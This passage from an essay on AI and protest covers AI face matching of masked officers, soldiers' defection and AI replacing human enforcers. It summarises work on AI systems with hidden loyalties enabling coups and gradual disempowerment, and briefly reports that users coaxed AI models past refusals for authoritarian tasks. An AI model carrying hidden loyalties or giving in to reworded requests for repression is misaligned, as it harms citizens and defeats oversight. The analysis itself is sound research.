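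The same dispute arises when officers cover their faces. US immigration agents wore masks during many arrests in 2025, and their superiors said the masks protected them from harassment. In August, Politico reported that Dominick Skinner, an activist based in the Netherlands, was using AI to identify them. His team took images in which at least 35 per cent of the face was visible, generated the rest, and searched for similar pictures. The generated part is a guess, so a confident match may rest on features the officer does not have. *Masking protest* (Sampson 2026), by a former UK biometrics commissioner, treats masks as a matter of accountability as well as identity. An official who uses force in public has a weaker claim to anonymity than a protester, but a wrong match could harm someone uninvolved.

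### The cases compared

| Case | Stage | What AI did, and for whom | What other tools did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, 2019 | After the protest | Apparently helped police name Glukhin and find him on the metro | Telegram carried the pictures that exposed him | A fine, then a European ruling after Russia had left the convention |
| Hong Kong, 2019–20 | During the protests | One activist's program matched officers' faces | Masks, umbrellas and lasers hid protesters' faces | The extradition bill failed, but a national security law followed |
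| Belarus, 2020 | During the protests | An emigrant's software matched masked riot police | Balaclavas hid officers' faces | Lukashenko stayed in power |
| Kenya, 2024 | Before and during | Chatbots explained the bill; government supporters made fakes | Social media and Zello helped protesters coordinate; phone records helped police trace them | Ruto dropped the bill and stayed in office |
| Nepal, 2025 | After the prime minister resigned | ChatGPT compared possible leaders for activists | Discord hosted the debate and vote | A new party won the election |
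| Georgia, 2024–26 | During and after each protest | Reportedly helped police name people to fine | Donation funds paid fines until the government seized them | Smaller daily protests continue, and so does the government |

These cases are not a random sample of protest movements. Most became famous because a crowd filled the streets or because journalists noticed an unusual use of technology. A group that the police broke up at its third meeting would not have become famous for either reason, but Dragu and Lupu's model implies that technology helps rulers most against such groups.

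The table also doesn't separate the effect of AI from the strength of the state. Protesters won most in Kenya and Nepal, where the security forces had less control and politicians had more to fear from the public. Russia and Belarus could have jailed their opponents without face recognition. The outcomes might therefore look much the same even if AI had made no difference.

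## Does AI free a regime from needing loyal people?

A ruler needs thousands of police officers, soldiers, censors and officials to stop a large protest, and any of them can refuse. In September 2025 Nepal's army responded to protests by asking the crowds to nominate a leader, whereas Iran's security forces shot protesters four months later.

### Soldiers have thresholds too

Repression is also a form of collective action. A soldier who is alone in refusing to fire can expect a court martial, but if his whole battalion refuses, the ruler may have nobody left to punish them. Each soldier therefore considers what the others are likely to do, as each protester does, and a few early refusals can set off many more. Officers also hide their opinions, since one who despises the ruler is safer obeying him until others stop.

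A ruler who needs fewer soldiers can be choosier about them. Suppose a country has 60,000 police and soldiers, of whom 12,000 would fire on a crowd whatever their colleagues did. If holding the capital takes 40,000, the ruler depends on at least 28,000 people who might waver. If machines cut the number he needs to 10,000, he can rely on the loyal 12,000, provided he can identify them, and keep everyone else in barracks. These numbers are invented, but AI could make defection much less dangerous to a ruler in this way long before it replaced every soldier.

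### What an army charges

In most dictatorships the police and specialised security agencies handle everyday repression. In *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik argues that these forces lack the people, equipment and training to put down an uprising of tens of thousands. Soldiers are therefore the dictator's "repressive agent of last resort". But whatever enables an army to crush a crowd also enables it to remove the dictator. Economists call this moral hazard, where the ruler hires someone to act for him but can't stop them using the job for their own ends.

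Tunisia's presidents kept the army small, poorly equipped and out of politics. Soldiers helped put down a strike in 1978 and riots in 1984 and 2008, and each time went straight back to barracks. When protests overwhelmed the police in the winter of 2010–11, the army's chief of staff, General Rachid Ammar, refused an order to help, and President Zine El Abidine Ben Ali fled.

Cuba in the 1930s had the opposite problem, because its governments could not keep order without the army. In 1936 President Miguel Mariano Gómez criticised the military budget and vetoed a bill that would have given the army a bigger role in rural schools. Congress impeached him at the request of the army chief, Fulgencio Batista. Rulers between these extremes give their armies privileges in return for loyalty, such as the army-run businesses of Egypt and Syria.

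Some rulers instead look for enforcers who have little in common with the crowd. Syria's Assad family favoured their own Alawi minority for key security posts, and as a result many officers feared they would fall with the regime. In 2011 Bahrain's monarchy survived with the help of 1,200 soldiers from Saudi Arabia.

Precautions against a coup can also backfire. Dahl (2016) found in *Military Defection* that security forces were more likely to defect where the ruler had taken many such precautions. Tunisia may illustrate why, since an army that gets little from the regime has little to lose by abandoning it.

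A ruler who stops protests early, before the army is needed, depends on security agents instead of soldiers. *Preventive Repression* (2018), a mathematical model of rulers and their security agencies, describes how these agents can exploit their work to gain political influence at the ruler's expense and to profit from corruption.

### Does defection decide the outcome?

Chenoweth and Stephan (2011) make the best-known case that defection matters. In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, they found that nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 were more than twice as effective as violent ones. They argue that this is partly because nonviolent campaigns attract more people, and high participation makes a regime's supporters, including soldiers, more likely to shift their loyalty.

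Crabtree and Holbein (2026) dispute the main finding in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* They reanalysed the data and concluded that Chenoweth and Stephan had misreported some results, and that modest changes to the statistical model undermined others. They argue that the data do not support such a large advantage for nonviolence, but they do not claim that it backfires. In April 2026 Chenoweth and Stephan issued an erratum with 13 pages of corrected tables. Their reply to the wider criticism appears to be an August 2026 working paper, listed on Chenoweth's *Data Projects* page as *Evidence for the Effectiveness of Nonviolent Resistance is Surprisingly Strong*.

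Defection could help a campaign even if peaceful campaigns had no general advantage over armed ones. Gates, Dahl and Nygård (2016) report in *Standing Idly by during the Revolution* that a nonviolent campaign is much more likely to succeed when security forces defect, which includes shirking as well as desertion. But soldiers also abandon rulers who are already losing, so the link probably exaggerates the effect of defection.

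Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, found that nonviolent campaigns made security forces more likely to shirk, criticise the regime or withdraw their support, while desertion and changing sides were more likely during violent campaigns. Peaceful protesters therefore benefit mostly from people who stay in their jobs and do them badly, such as a policeman who arrives late or a camera operator who looks away. If AI software did the camera operator's job, that help would disappear.

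### Watching with fewer people

Software already does some surveillance. Roberts told Truex that before AI, the number of people governments could recruit, train and monitor limited how much surveillance they could do. Those people sometimes had to report on their own friends, and they could lie, take bribes or leave things out.

Under the assumptions used earlier for censorship, 17 reviewers would need about a month to read a million messages by hand, while one person could check the messages flagged by an LLM in under four working days. The ruler would then have to keep one person loyal instead of 17, and 16 fewer people would see what the public is complaining about.

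Software can also reduce the discretion of the officials who remain. In Shanghai, a prosecutor who overrides the sentencing software already leaves a record of his leniency. Even without robots, a government could use similar tools on its police, for example by checking whether a patrol went where its commander sent it, or by searching officers' messages for complaints. That would make it harder for officers with doubts to find one another.

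Some of these savings seem to be real, since Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police hired less after buying face recognition. But the ruler still depends on the judgement of his local officials. Pan told Truex that Chinese officials accept many false positives because they are so anxious not to miss a real threat. Better software does not remove that motive. If a local official sets the cut-off for flagging people, he will choose one that suits his career.

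### Enforcing without people

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes the larger claim that AI will replace the people who use force. Autocrats today need people to carry out their orders, and people "often have limits in how inhumane they are willing to be". Machines would have no such limits. He imagines millions or billions of AI-controlled armed drones that could defeat any army and follow every citizen. A powerful enough AI could also read a country's communications and list everyone who disagreed with the government, including people who had never said so openly.

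Amodei worries most that such weapons would leave too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He applies this to democracies too, because their safeguards against turning the army on the public depend partly on how many people would have to take part. He argues that ordinary citizens could not defend themselves without AI as powerful as the government's, which they would not have. Amodei has a stake in this debate, since his company, Anthropic, supplies AI to US intelligence and defence agencies and he argues that democracies should arm themselves with it. He also names AI companies, including by implication his own, as a possible threat.

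In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply the same reasoning to seizures of power. Coup plotters have always needed the cooperation of many others, and AI that could do the work of soldiers and officials would remove that obstacle. They identify three dangers: AI systems built to be loyal to one leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and a small group with exclusive access to the most powerful systems. A sitting president could use the same methods to stay in office, and a coup would then be hard to distinguish from the repression of protest.

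Citizens can lose their hold on the state without anyone planning a takeover. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that states serve their people largely because they need their work, taxes and military service. A government cannot harm the population too badly if its police and soldiers come from that population. They compare a future state that relies on AI with today's "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can listen less to their citizens because they tax them less.

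On this view, protest would weaken even if police used no force against protesters, because strikes work by withholding labour and machines could replace some of that labour. Suppose a strike by a third of a country's workers stops a third of its output. If machines produced half of everything, the same share of workers could stop only a sixth. Each step towards that level of automation might look like ordinary efficiency, such as a cheaper tax office or a border post with fewer guards.

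*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such accounts for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people steadily lose influence. The assumption matters for protest because AI depends on power stations, chip factories and data centres. As long as people build and run these, they can strike, and a government that relied on AI would be more vulnerable to strikes in those few places than it is now.

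### The people who remain

For now, people review most serious alerts and make nearly all arrests. Even in China, as Carrozza and colleagues point out, control rests on neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police stations that predate the cameras. They think AI makes more difference to governments that never had such a network and can now buy a partial substitute. Those governments would need fewer people to watch residents, but they would still need people to make arrests.

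A regime that buys AI to replace loyal people becomes dependent on the supplier. Pan observed to Truex that if other authoritarian governments used Chinese models for surveillance, China could cut them off, and American companies could do the same to governments using their models. A government can avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own computers, but then it needs engineers who can maintain it. If the seller has exaggerated what the system can do, the ruler may not find out until a protest is under way. Suppliers' documents can also leak, as they did with Geedge and FindFace.

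AI models might also refuse, as ChatGPT did over the Takaichi campaign, but this is weak protection because users can work around a refusal. Truex mentions tests in which Andy Hall asked AI models to help with authoritarian tasks and eventually coaxed them into helping. Unlike with a soldier, users can reword a refused request many times with little effort, and the model's owner may be able to retrain it.

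Svolik's problem would therefore survive in a different form. A dictator who replaced his army with machines would have to trust whoever built and ran them, and could not easily check for the hidden loyalties that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe. This group would be much smaller than an army, so each defection could matter more. If 1 per cent of 100,000 soldiers refuse to fire, 99,000 remain. But if 200 technicians run a machine army, any one of them can disable it, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one will is 87 per cent. A careful ruler would make sure that no technician could do this alone, and he could afford to pay 200 people far better than 100,000.

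Iran is the clearest recent case of a regime that had the software and still needed people with guns. In January 2026 it relied on live ammunition and, according to Anastasopoulos and Lian, on foreign Shia militias, an older way to deal with soldiers who might not shoot their neighbours. This is good evidence about what kept the regime in power that month, but weak evidence against Amodei, because Iran had nothing like the machines he describes. His argument is a forecast about much more powerful AI, and he accepts that most of the weapons in use in Ukraine when he wrote were not fully autonomous.

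### What would show that enforcement is changing?

The forecast would begin to come true when rulers could use force with the agreement of fewer people. The sign of this would be a machine that selects people in a crowd and uses force against them without anyone approving each decision. New equipment alone at a protest would not be enough. A drone that films a crowd replaces a helicopter, and a drone that drops tear gas still needs an operator to press the button.

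Another sign that AI had reduced a regime's need for loyal people would be if it once took 20,000 officers to clear 100,000 people from a square and later took 2,000. The comparison would be fair only if both operations used similar force, because a few men with machine guns can also empty a square. Both totals would also have to include militias and foreign troops, which a government may leave off its own payroll.

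Svolik's account suggests how outsiders might detect that a ruler needs his army less, even without access to any weapon. Armies win businesses, budgets and immunity because the ruler cannot do without them. If rulers who faced serious unrest began to take these privileges away, and the generals did not resist, that would suggest, though not prove, that the rulers needed the generals less. A ruler might also do this because he had found a more loyal militia.

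The most convincing evidence that AI had freed a regime from needing loyal people would be an uprising like Tunisia's in which a huge crowd filled the capital, the army refused to move against it, most of the police went home, and the government still cleared the streets. One case could have other explanations, such as a crowd that was already tired. But if it happened more than once, protesters could no longer expect to win by persuading soldiers and police.
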